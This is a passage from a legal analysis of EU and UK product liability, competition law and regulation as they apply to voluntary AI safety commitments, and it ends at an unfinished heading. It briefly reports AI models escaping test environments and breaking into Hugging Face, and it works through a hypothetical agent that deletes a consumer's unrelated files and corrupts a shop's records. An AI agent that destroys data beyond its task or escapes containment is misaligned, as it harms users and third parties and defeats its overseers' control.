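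An unpublished assessment is harder to classify. A rival company could argue that the knowledge in it was not accessible, relying on *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), in which the Court of Justice held that knowledge counts only if it was accessible when the product went into circulation. The company that wrote the assessment has a much weaker argument, because it would struggle to prove that a fault it had found was impossible to find.

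Knowing about a general risk may be enough to defeat the development risks defence. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. The English High Court rejected the defence because doctors knew that some blood carried the virus, even though they could not test for it. On that reasoning, a developer that publicly warns that AI agents may take destructive actions could lose the defence even if no test would have revealed the fault in a particular model.

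In a negligence claim, the victim must prove that the missing outside test would probably have revealed the fault, whereas a product liability claim only requires the victim to connect the damage to the defect. The test becomes relevant in product liability only if the developer uses the development risk defence and so has to prove that the fault was undiscoverable. The developer's own framework would not help with that, because it presents outside testing as a useful way to find faults.

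The relevant period can also extend beyond release. A product remains within the manufacturer's control while the manufacturer can update it, and the directive takes account of scientific knowledge throughout that time. A developer that runs its model on its own servers must therefore keep up with new research. It also cannot escape liability by arguing that the defect appeared after release if the cause was its own software or the lack of an update needed for safety.

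Member states may restrict the development risk defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it and that Hungary limits it for medicines. Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

A company has a separate defence if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. This could matter if a model escapes during testing, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did in 2026. The defence would be weaker if the developer was already using the model in its ordinary business in the EU, because first commercial use there can count as putting a product into service.

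### The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987

The main statute in Great Britain still follows the EU's 1985 rules. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 reformed product safety law but, as Baker McKenzie (2026) points out, did not change strict liability. Northern Ireland, by contrast, must implement the new directive by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*, so a consumer in Belfast may soon have stronger rights than one in Manchester.

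The 1987 Act defines a product as "any goods or electricity". It covers a faulty robot and probably the software inside it, but it is doubtful whether it covers software that a customer downloads or uses online. In 2018, the Court of Appeal held that software supplied electronically was not "goods" under the rules on commercial agents. The EU's Court of Justice reached the opposite conclusion on those rules in 2021, but neither ruling concerned the 1987 Act. Pinsent Masons describes the Act as applying to physical products, which is the safer assumption for anyone planning a claim.

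In the UK, a product is defective if its safety is "not such as persons generally are entitled to expect", a test close to the EU's. The court considers the product's marketing, instructions, warnings and likely uses, and when it was supplied. A safety promise in an advertisement would therefore be relevant.

Three cases about artificial hips show how much weight courts give to standards and regulators. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), the High Court held that a steel component was not defective, even though it broke about three years after surgery. Complying with technical standards and obtaining regulatory approval could both carry considerable weight because experts had set the requirements with safety in mind, but neither gave the manufacturer an automatic defence.

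*Gee v DePuy* (2018) concerned more than 300 patients whose metal-on-metal hip implants had shed debris into the surrounding tissue. The High Court again treated compliance as relevant and found that the claimants had not proved a defect. It also held that a court assessing a product's safety at the time of supply may use evidence that emerged later. A claimant could therefore rely on research done after an AI model's release, though the developer might then try to use the development risk defence.

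In *Hastings v Finsbury Orthopaedics* (2022), a Scottish patient relied on regulators' warnings about metal-on-metal hips and on the withdrawal of his hip implant from the market. The Supreme Court unanimously dismissed his claim. The warnings and withdrawal could support a claim but did not prove one, and the statistics did not reliably show that this hip failed more often than the alternatives. Under this judgment, as under the EU directive, a developer can withdraw an AI model as a precaution without conceding that it was defective.

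These cases are of only limited help to a company that follows a voluntary AI code. The hip manufacturers had complied with product-specific standards under a mandatory approval system. The Commission has found the GPAI Code adequate, but nobody certifies that a signatory's model is safe. The Seoul commitments deserve even less weight, because each company sets its own thresholds.

The 1987 Act has no presumptions like those in Article 10 of the directive. British claimants must prove the defect and its causal link to the damage, although they do not have to identify the defect's exact cause. In *Ide v ATB Sales* (2008), a cyclist succeeded after his handlebar broke because the court found that a defect was the probable explanation. This would be harder to show for an AI agent that may have misinterpreted its instructions.

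The Act also has a development risk defence, and its wording is more generous to producers than the directive's. The test is whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". A developer could argue that the defence covers a fault that was discoverable in theory but that the industry could not reasonably have found. In *Commission v United Kingdom*, the Court of Justice refused to hold that the wording broke EU law, partly because no British court had interpreted it too generously. Published risk assessments would weaken the defence in Britain too, since they show what other producers have discovered.

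### The Law Commission's review

The Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law of England and Wales, considers the 1987 Act "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI, according to the terms of reference for its review, *Product Liability* (2025). The Law Commissions of England and Scotland had already raised doubts about software in November 2018, while working on automated vehicles (Oxford Law Blogs, 2019).

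The consultation on reform opened on 8 October 2026 and closes on 14 January 2027. According to the project's page, the Law Commission's *Product liability*, a final report should follow in late 2027. The provisional proposals would bring Britain much closer to the new EU rules:

- "product" would include software and AI systems, however the company supplies them;
- courts would have a more structured test for defects;
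- claimants would have a rebuttable presumption of defect in cases of "exceptional evidential difficulties";
- compensation would cover destroyed or corrupted data, and property used for both private and professional purposes;
- the existing defences would remain, with changes to suit digital products.

"Exceptional" sounds more demanding than the directive's "excessive", so British claimants might still find it harder than EU claimants to prove a defect in an AI system. Even if the Law Commission recommends every proposal, Parliament would have to legislate before any of them became law.

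The UK government is considering a related reform. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) reports that the October 2026 budget promised a consultation in 2027 on who should be liable for breaches caused by insecure technology. The consultation will build on the Law Commission's work and could mark a change for the UK, which has relied on voluntary codes for software security.

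### The consumer's destroyed files

Suppose the consumer asked the agent to sort their holiday bookings, and it deleted two unrelated folders, one of family photographs and one of invoices for freelance work. The agent also left the consumer's laptop, which they used for both work and leisure, unable to start. The consumer lives in an EU country that has transposed the new directive, and the developer released the model after 9 December 2026.

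The consumer may not need the safety framework. Deleting unrelated folders during an ordinary task looks like an obvious malfunction, so the court would probably presume a defect, and lost files are the typical result of such a fault. The developer could try to rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the consumer had told the agent to clear disk space. The framework would be more useful if the instructions were ambiguous and the consumer needed the developer's internal tests to show that the agent often made such mistakes.

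The next table compares the losses each regime compensates. The British column assumes that a court treats the agent as a product, which is unlikely if the consumer used it online.

| Loss | New EU directive | Consumer Protection Act 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| €800 to recover the photographs | Yes | Doubtful, because data may not count as property |
| Distress over photographs that nobody can recover | Only if national law compensates it | No, unless it amounts to a psychiatric injury |
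| €400 to recover the invoices | No, because the consumer used them for work | No |
| €600 to repair the laptop | Yes, despite the mixed use | Only if the consumer used it mainly for private purposes |

Under the directive, the consumer could recover €1,400 plus any compensation for distress. In Britain, they would probably recover nothing, because a court is unlikely to accept an online agent as a product. If it did, the most they could recover for the photographs and the laptop would also be €1,400, and only if the court treated the photographs as property and the consumer used the laptop mainly for private purposes. The EU treats mixed use inconsistently, compensating damage to a laptop used partly for work but not the loss of a file used partly for work. A consumer with a free backup of the photographs would have no financial loss to claim for them.

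Covington (2025) notes that the new directive covers property damage of any amount. The 1985 rules had a €500 threshold, and the 1987 Act excludes property claims of £275 or less. Most people would not go to court over a €1,400 loss, but a consumer association could combine many such claims in a collective action.

The developer's subscription terms could not limit this liability, although the cap in its contract with the bank could limit what it owes the bank. If the bank had built the agent, the consumer could sue the bank as manufacturer of the agent and, if the model was defective, the developer as manufacturer of a component. Either might have to pay the full amount and then seek a contribution from the other. Since the developer is based outside the EU, the consumer may also be able to sue its authorised representative there. The directive makes such representatives liable for defective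 products, and one appointed under the AI Act could well fall within the directive's definition. Any such representative should ask the developer for an indemnity.

A British consumer would do better under the Consumer Rights Act 2015. A trader who supplies digital content under a contract must repair any damage it causes to the consumer's device or other digital content, or pay compensation, if reasonable care and skill would have prevented the damage. This rule avoids the doubts about whether software is a product and data is property, but liability again depends on reasonable care, so the broken promise of an outside test would be useful evidence here too.

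Neither regime compensates the owner of the online shop for the customer records the agent corrupted. The directive compensates only natural persons and excludes data used for professional purposes, and the 1987 Act excludes business property. The shop, whether in Manchester, Paris or Munich, would still have to prove fault.

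## Competition law limits on commitments made together

Competition law can penalise companies for keeping a safety promise if they made it jointly with their rivals and it reduces competition between them, whereas consumer, contract and liability law mainly penalise companies for breaking such promises.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and concerted practices between companies, and decisions by trade associations, that may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of restricting competition. Chapter I of the UK's Competition Act 1998 does the same for trade within the UK. Both laws list examples, including agreements that limit or control "technical development", and a joint promise to slow AI development fits those words closely. Both can apply to an agreement made in California if it has immediate, substantial and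 foreseeable effects on the EU or UK market.

The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide turnover, or €400 million for the fictional London developer, and customers who lost money can claim damages. An unlawful agreement is also void, so if rivals agreed to pause in breach of Article 101 and one carried on, the others could not sue it for breaking the agreement.

### Agreements and concerted practices

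Under competition law, an agreement exists once companies express a shared intention to behave in a particular way on the market. It does not have to be written or legally binding. In 1970, the EU's Court of Justice treated a "gentlemen's agreement" between quinine producers as an agreement under what is now Article 101. Calling a commitment "voluntary" or "morally binding" therefore helps a signatory under contract law but not under competition law.

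In a concerted practice, companies knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition, but without reaching an agreement. One meeting can be enough, as the Court held in *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), where mobile phone operators had discussed cutting their payments to dealers. The Court presumes that a company that stays in the market uses what it learned from its rivals. An executive who hears a competitor's launch date at a safety workshop should therefore object, leave and have the objection recorded.

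A company can always decide to slow down alone. Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. This is lawful if Anthropic made the decision independently. The law is less clear about a conditional offer, such as Anthropic's statement, quoted by Lawfare, that it would expect to slow down or pause if its leading rivals verifiably did too.

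Making such an offer publicly does not remove the risk. The Commission investigated container shipping lines that had publicly announced intended price increases weeks in advance, and in 2016 it accepted their commitments to change the practice. The comparison is not exact, because an offer to pause is also addressed to governments and the public. But if rivals responded by slowing down, an authority could reasonably ask whether they had acted independently.

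### Restrictions by object and by effect

A restriction "by object" is harmful enough by its nature that the authority does not have to prove its effects. Fixing prices and limiting output are typical examples. For a restriction "by effect", the authority must compare the market with how it would have been without the agreement, and show that the agreement has appreciably harmed competition.

An Irish case about beef processors is probably the closest precedent for a joint pause. The processors had too much capacity and planned to cut it by 25%, with those that stayed in business paying those that left. A government task force had recommended a scheme of this kind. In 2008, the Court of Justice held that the plan restricted competition by object, even if the processors only wanted to rescue their industry. Their reasons could count only in deciding whether the plan qualified for an exemption.

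AI developers could reply that a short delay to fix a dangerous fault is very different from a permanent cut in capacity, and that courts interpret the "object" category narrowly. This argument is reasonable for a delay limited to one dangerous capability, but weaker for a general slowdown, whose whole purpose is to make rivals develop their products more slowly than they would if they were competing.

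The classification also affects which defences are available. Some rules that serve a legitimate public interest fall outside Article 101 if they restrict competition no more than necessary, but in *European Superleague* (2023) the Court confirmed that restrictions by object cannot escape Article 101 in this way.

### Which safety promises are risky

| What rivals do together | Risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
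| Each publishes its own safety framework | Low | Each company decides what to promise, and anyone can read it |
| All meet a common minimum standard, such as a set of tests before release | Low | They can still compete by doing more |
| They warn each other about a security flaw or dangerous behaviour | Low, with care | The warning may reveal an unannounced product |
| They exchange release dates or plans for new capabilities | High | A company that knows no rival is about to overtake it has less reason to hurry |
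| They agree to delay or withhold models | Highest | They stop competing on the thing customers want most, a better model |

The Seoul promise not to deploy a model with intolerable risks carries less competition law risk than it appears to, because each company applies its own thresholds and none has to stop because another has. The promise would move to the bottom row of the table if the signatories agreed that all of them would stop whenever one reached a common threshold.

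Outside evaluators can reduce the risk by collecting sensitive information from each developer and publishing only general findings. But an evaluator who works inside several companies will learn when each plans to release its next model, and passing this on to the others could be an unlawful exchange of information between rivals. The evaluator's contract should forbid such disclosure.

In the UK, individuals who agree that competing companies will limit supply or production can also face up to five years in prison. They have a defence if they did not intend to conceal the arrangement from customers or from the CMA, so executives who openly announce a pause are unlikely to go to prison for it, though their companies could still be fined.

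### The carmakers that agreed not to clean more than the law required

In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for going beyond the discussion of technical standards that competition law allows. They and Daimler had held regular technical meetings between 2009 and 2014 about AdBlue, a liquid that removes harmful nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. A larger AdBlue tank lets a car clean its exhaust more thoroughly or go longer between refills.

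The companies agreed on tank sizes and refill ranges and exchanged sensitive information. This assured each company that the others would not compete by cleaning exhaust beyond the legal minimum, although they had the technology. The Commission treated the conduct as a restriction by object. Daimler avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel.

This was the Commission's first cartel decision based solely on limiting technical development, with no price-fixing or market-sharing. The Commission reduced the fines by 20% because the question was new, and AI developers would now have a weaker case for the same reduction. It also told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, including a standard filler neck for the AdBlue tank and discussions of the liquid's quality.

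Suppose the London developer and its rivals meet to discuss how to carry out the external evaluations in the GPAI Code. They may work out a common test for whether an agent deletes files without permission. If they then agree that none of them will commission more outside testing than the Code calls for, they are doing much the same thing as the carmakers did.

An agreement about publicity can be unlawful too. In April 2025, the Commission imposed fines of about €458 million, and the CMA about £78 million, on carmakers and trade bodies over the recycling of old cars. Among other things, the manufacturers had agreed not to compete in advertising how recyclable their cars were. An agreement between AI developers on which safety results to leave out of their model cards could carry a similar risk.

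A pause differs from both cases in its purpose, since the carmakers agreed to do less for the environment and the developers would be trying to make AI safer. That purpose could help the developers qualify for an exemption, but it does not take a pause outside Article 101.

### When the benefits justify a restriction

Under Article 101(3), an agreement that restricts competition is lawful if the companies prove that it:

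1. produces real benefits, such as technical or economic progress;
2. gives consumers a fair share of them;
3. contains only restrictions that are indispensable to achieving them;
4. does not eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

Section 9 of the UK's Competition Act sets essentially the same test.

Suppose the London developer and four rivals agree not to release any new model for six months while they work out how to stop agents escaping from test environments. Preventing cyberattacks by escaped agents is a real benefit, but the developers would need evidence that the extra time is likely to produce a solution. Consumers of AI would share in the benefit because they use the computers that those agents might attack.

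The third condition is harder to meet, because the developers would have to explain why they could not instead research the problem jointly while continuing to release models, or hold back only the most capable agents. The fourth would be harder still if the five companies included every leading developer, although they might argue that they would still compete on price and with their existing models. A six-month pause on all new models would probably fail, but a few weeks' delay for one dangerous capability might pass.

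Before 2004, companies could ask the Commission to approve such an agreement in advance, but they now have to assess its legality themselves. Constantin (2026) concludes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Europe has no waiver to grant. This is true of formal exemptions for individual agreements, but the Commission can still give informal guidance on new questions. In April 2020, it sent a comfort letter to manufacturers of generic medicines that wanted to coordinate supplies to hospitals during the pandemic. In July 2025, it issued guidance letters on two other forms of cooperation, including a sustainability agreement in ports. Such letters do not bind the courts, but they make a fine unlikely if the companies described their plans accurately.

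### Guidance on joint standards

The Commission's 2023 horizontal guidelines on cooperation between competitors set out when a standard normally does not restrict competition. Any competitor in the affected market must be able to take part in writing it, the procedure must be transparent, compliance must be voluntary, and access to the standard must be on fair terms. Most safety standards could meet these conditions. The GPAI Code is easier to defend than a private agreement because independent experts wrote it in a public process and companies are free to refuse it.

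A closed group of developers would have more difficulty complying with competition law. *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that leading developers privately discussed creating a new safety body. If that body sets standards, it should let smaller rivals participate, since they may be unable to afford tests designed by and for the largest companies.

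The guidelines add a "soft safe harbour" for sustainability standards. To qualify, a standard must be open and voluntary. Companies must remain free to exceed it and must not exchange more sensitive information than necessary. In addition, either the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the participants' combined market share must not exceed 20%. The guidelines define sustainability broadly enough to include human rights and resilient infrastructure, so some AI safety standards may qualify. An agreement to pause would not qualify, because it is not a standard that participants can exceed.

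In the UK, the CMA gives similar advice on standards in its guidance on horizontal agreements. Under its 2023 Green Agreements Guidance, the CMA counts the benefits to all UK consumers from agreements that combat climate change, whereas the Commission generally counts wider benefits only if the people who gain are largely the same as the consumers in the affected market. The CMA also says it does not expect to fine companies that discussed a green agreement with it in advance and dealt with any concerns it raised. AI safety agreements have no equivalent guidance. If such guidance existed, developers could count the benefit to people who never use AI but depend on hospitals and banks that an AI-driven cyberattack might disable.

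### What government encouragement is worth

Governments invited companies to sign the Seoul commitments and the White House text, but an invitation does not make an unlawful agreement lawful. Companies have a defence only if the law required their conduct or left them no room to compete. In 2001, during the crisis over mad cow disease, French farmers and slaughterhouses agreed to set minimum prices and suspend beef imports. The agriculture minister had encouraged them, but the Commission still fined their federations in 2003. Encouragement by public authorities can reduce a fine, so a company that took part in a meeting at a government's request would cite that request.

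A US antitrust waiver would not bind EU or UK competition authorities. Developers that received one would still need to satisfy Article 101(3) and its UK equivalent before jointly pausing releases in Europe.

The Competition Act allows British ministers to exclude an agreement from Chapter I for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". They used this power in 2020 to let supermarkets coordinate food supplies during the pandemic. A similar order could permit a defined AI pause in the UK, though not in the EU.

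### Proposals to slow down together

The idea gained support in July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI researchers signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. Constantin describes him as asking Washington for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, quickly backed Amodei's call to slow down.

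Four days later, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised to invite the main developers to discuss how Europe could support these efforts (European Commission, *State of the Union 2026*, 2026). She set no date, according to *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026). Her speech offers political encouragement but no exemption from Article 101. The Commission's competition officials may be less enthusiastic, since Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports their chief's view that competition in AI reduces risk. As of 6 December 2026, the CMA does not appear to have taken a public position on a coordinated slowdown.

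Four consumers in the United States have already filed a lawsuit claiming that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI agreed to slow AI development (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. The lawsuit does not establish that an agreement existed, but it shows why lawyers worry when executives endorse each other's plans on social media.

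### Should safety cooperation have its own exemption?

Supporters of an exemption argue that uncertainty alone can prevent useful cooperation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, fears that the risk of an investigation deters joint testing and information-sharing even when they are clearly beneficial. His argument concerns American law, but European companies face a similar problem because they must judge for themselves whether their agreements are lawful and risk a fine if they are wrong. A pause poses a further problem that joint testing does not, because a developer that stops alone may lose customers to one that continues. Each developer may therefore prefer to slow down, but only if the others do too.

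Opponents of an exemption doubt that it is needed and question the companies' motives. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks American developers can already do more collective safety work than the debate suggests, and most of the lower-risk cooperation in the table above is lawful in Europe too. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies sought a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, which goes far beyond permission to talk to each other.

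European critics also suspect the leading AI companies of protecting their position. Xinhua's *欧洲人士质疑美企提议放缓AI研发是“出于私利”* (2026) quotes Mistral AI's complaint that these companies want rules that favour them and hold back competitors. France's finance minister, Roland Lescure, made a similar point. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei proposed slowing it. The proposal can still be good if it is self-interested, but that self-interest is a reason not to let the companies write the terms.

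There is a fair case for clearer guidance on safety research, testing and warnings, modelled on the CMA's green guidance, but a weak one for a general exemption covering pauses. Such an exemption would let a few companies decide how fast a whole industry develops, and it would not bind a rival that refused to join a pause. Legislation could bind every developer, and a company that merely obeys a statute has not made an agreement with its competitors. In his November essay, Amodei proposes laws with "speed limits" on AI that improves itself.

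Legislation may come too late to address an urgent danger. In the meantime, a British public policy order or a Commission comfort letter could cover a short pause, provided it named the models, set an end date and barred the companies from discussing their prices and other plans.

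## How voluntary AI rules become mandatory

Once a practice in a voluntary commitment becomes law, companies normally have the same duties whether or not they signed the commitment. Signatories may find those duties easier to meet because they have already done some of the work.

Three sets of voluntary rules have gone most or all of the way from promise to law:

| Voluntary text | Mandatory rules | Time between them |
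|---|---|---|
| UK code for connected consumer devices, October 2018 | Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, with duties from April 2024 | Five and a half years |
| EU code on disinformation, October 2018 | Audits of code commitments under the Digital Services Act, from July 2025 | Nearly seven years |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | AI Act duties on systemic risk, which the GPAI Code of July 2025 explains how to meet | 14 months to the code, and just over two years to enforcement |

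### Passwords on cameras and toys

In 2018, many internet-connected cameras, toys and door locks left the factory with the same simple password, so an attacker who knew it could take over thousands of them. The UK government published a voluntary code with 13 guidelines. The first three asked manufacturers to stop using default passwords, give the public a way to report security flaws, and keep software updated. HP and Centrica Hive, which sold smart heating controls, were the first companies to sign up. Ministers said that year they would rather leave the problem to the market but would legislate if security did not improve quickly.

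Manufacturers were slow to improve. Surveys by the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, found that about one in ten had a public policy for reporting flaws in 2018 and roughly a quarter in 2022, by which time they knew a law was coming.

The 2022 Act and its regulations made parts of the first three guidelines compulsory. Each device must have a unique password or let the user choose one, and the manufacturer must publish a contact for reporting flaws. Parliament weakened the guideline on updates. The code asked manufacturers to provide updates promptly, but the law only requires them to state the minimum period for which they will provide security updates, which can be as short as they choose.

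The other ten guidelines, on subjects such as encrypted communication and secure storage of login details, did not become duties under the Act. Data protection law already covered some of the same subjects. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will make many of these practices compulsory from December 2027, so British manufacturers that sell in the EU will have to adopt them anyway.

HP gained no legal advantage by signing. Every manufacturer faces the same maximum fine of £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The regulations treat a manufacturer as compliant if it meets specified parts of a European technical standard that grew out of the code, whether or not it signed. Adopting the practices early was therefore useful, but signing added little.

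### Disinformation: from promises to audits

Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla were among the first to sign the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation in October 2018. When the Commission reviewed the code in 2020, it found that signatories had applied it unevenly and supplied too little data to judge the results. A stronger version with 44 commitments followed in June 2022. In February 2025, the Commission and the board of national regulators accepted it as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. This took effect on 1 July.

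The conversion did not turn each commitment into a legal duty. It brought the commitments within the audits that Article 37 of the DSA requires of platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU:

1. The platform chooses which commitments to sign.
2. Once a year, it pays an independent auditor to check whether it has kept them, along with its duties under the DSA.
3. The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one.
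4. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the platform has a month to adopt a report on how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it will not.
5. The Commission receives the audit and can use it as evidence in an investigation.

The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaching the DSA, including for failing to have the audit done. Breaking a code commitment is not in itself grounds for a fine.

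Some of the code's subjects are now covered by legal duties. The DSA makes very large platforms keep a public database of their adverts and give qualified researchers access to data, and a separate regulation has governed political advertising since October 2025. In January 2025, however, Google told the Commission that it would not build fact-checks into its search results or YouTube, and that it would drop its fact-checking commitments before the conversion. Democracy Reporting International, a research group in Berlin, calculated that the large platforms had signed up to 31% fewer of the code's measures than in 2022.

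The prospect of audits thus gave companies a reason to promise less, and an AI developer could react the same way. If a law provided for annual audits of safety frameworks, the fictional London developer might delete its promise to get an outside test before every release, and the audit would then not cover testing.

Twitter, now X, left the code altogether in May 2023. This spared it an audit of its code commitments but did not change its duties under the DSA. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million over its misleading blue "verified" badges, its inadequate advert database and its obstruction of researchers. The code also covered adverts and research access, but X would have had these DSA duties even if it had remained a signatory.

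Signatories can cite their participation as evidence that they comply with the DSA. The DSA lists cooperation through codes of conduct among the ways a platform can reduce the risks it creates, although according to a recital, taking part does not by itself create a presumption of compliance. The same recital allows the Commission to consider a platform's unexplained refusal to participate when deciding whether it has broken the law. These benefits of signing are modest, and signatories must undergo an extra audit that X avoids.

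### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The Seoul commitments cannot have inspired the AI Act's duties on systemic risk, because EU governments gave the Act its final approval on 21 May 2024, the day of the Seoul announcement. Their influence was on the GPAI Code. Article 55 leaves the method to providers, and the Seoul signatories had just promised to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published theirs. The drafters of the code adopted this kind of document and added detail:

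| Promise at Seoul | Version in the GPAI Code | Effect of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Give the AI Office the full framework, and publish a summary if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Stricter towards the regulator, weaker towards the public |
| Set risk thresholds | Define levels of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and estimate when a model will reach the next one | More detailed, though the company still sets the levels |
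| Do not develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the thresholds | Do not proceed unless the risks are acceptable | Largely the same |
| Explain how, if at all, outsiders assess the risks | Have independent outsiders evaluate the model, with exceptions | Much stricter |

The code also requires every signatory to its safety chapter to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Under the Seoul text, companies could choose which risks to assess.

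This conversion is less complete than the one for connected devices, because the code is still only one way to meet Article 55.

Seoul signatories that had kept their promise had a practical advantage, because they could adapt an existing framework while others had to write one. They may also have influenced the rules by giving the drafters working examples. But companies did not need to have signed to take part formally in the drafting. The Commission invited providers of general-purpose models to their own workshops with the experts who wrote the code, and included hundreds of other participants in the wider process. A company that wants to shape future rules therefore needs to publish methods that work and take part when officials draft them, since signing a pledge may make an invitation more likely but is a poor substitute for doing either.

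### Britain's promise of binding rules

The UK has not yet turned any of its AI safety commitments into law, although the Labour Party promised to do so before it won the 2024 election. In its manifesto, the party proposed binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech that July, the government said it would seek to establish appropriate legislation. In November 2024, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that a bill would follow in 2025 and make the voluntary agreements on testing models legally binding.

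No such bill appeared. By mid-2025, ministers were planning a broader one that would also cover copyright, which delayed it to a later parliamentary session. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026, a peer complained that the government was legislating on cybersecurity but had "hesitated on a comparable approach to AI safety" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The next month, Andy Burnham's new government disbanded the science and technology department that Kyle had led. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) describes the pressure on ministers to explain their AI strategy.

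Since then, the government has neither dropped the idea nor adopted it. A spokesperson quoted in Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026) said in September, "We should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient". A week later, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to the chair of the Commons business committee that he was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

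At the Labour conference that followed, he sounded less keen, saying he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). One reason he gave was that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese's publication partner Tech Policy Press that this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, but it can lawfully train on material it owns or has licensed. The argument also doesn't cover models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain, which are the ones most British customers use.

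### The committee's ten gaps

Two parliamentary committees have pressed for a statute. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights examined AI's effects on rights such as privacy and equality in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) and called for comprehensive legislation. The government's reply on 20 November emphasised the role of existing regulators.

The more detailed case on frontier models is in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by a committee of Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs. It identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework and makes recommendations on each. Comparing them with the Seoul text and EU law shows how much a British statute could add:

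| Gap in the UK | Nearest voluntary promise | Position in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds | Each Seoul signatory sets its own thresholds | Signatories to the GPAI Code set their own, and the AI Office can question them |
| Statutory powers to obtain access to models | Testing agreements with AISI | The Commission can demand access for an evaluation |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Explain how, if at all, outsiders are involved | The GPAI Code generally calls for external evaluation |
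| Controls on internal use, training and containment | Assess risks before and during training, as appropriate | The code covers development, but the Act exempts testing before release |
| Safety evidence before release | Assess risks before deployment | Signatories to the code's safety chapter report on each model to the AI Office, normally before release |
| Mandatory incident reporting | No specific promise | Mandatory for models with systemic risk |
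| Power to restrict or halt deployment | Companies promise to stop themselves | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | No specific promise | Open models with systemic risk have the duties in Article 55 |
| Liability and redress | No specific promise | New product liability rules cover software |
| Protection for whistleblowers | No specific promise | EU whistleblower law covers breaches of the AI Act |

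"Irreversible release" means publishing a model's weights, because a developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

The gap in **model access** matters most to AISI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. Suppose AISI concluded that the London developer's agent could break into hospital computers, and the developer disagreed. AISI could publish its concerns if its agreement with the developer allowed it, but it could not stop the release. A right of access would let AISI test the model without the developer's consent, but it would not let anyone block the release, so the committee treats the lack of a power to stop releases as a separate gap.

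The committee wants the law to require developers to report incidents. Developers can currently choose whether to tell the government that an agent escaped from a test, unless data protection or another existing law requires a report. The companies most willing to report incidents attract the most criticism, while those that stay silent avoid it. Requiring every developer to report would remove that disadvantage.

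**Liability** is harder to settle in a single clause. One of the committee's five proposed approaches would place a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. This could help the stranger whose computer system the agent disrupted, who would no longer have to persuade a court to recognise a new duty of care. But a statutory duty gives victims a right to compensation only if Parliament intends it to. Since 2013, for example, an employer's breach of most health and safety regulations has not alone entitled an injured worker to damages. A bill would therefore have to specify whether victims could sue or only a regulator could enforce the duty.

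The government's work on liability is at an early stage. In the October budget, it promised to consult on liability for cyber breaches. Martin calls this the first formal pledge of its kind by a British government, but it takes up one bullet point in a 166-page document. It leaves open whether ministers want a right to compensation, legal obligations on software companies, or both.

A select committee cannot make law. The government normally replies to a report like this within two months, so its answer should come by mid-January 2027.

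### The clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

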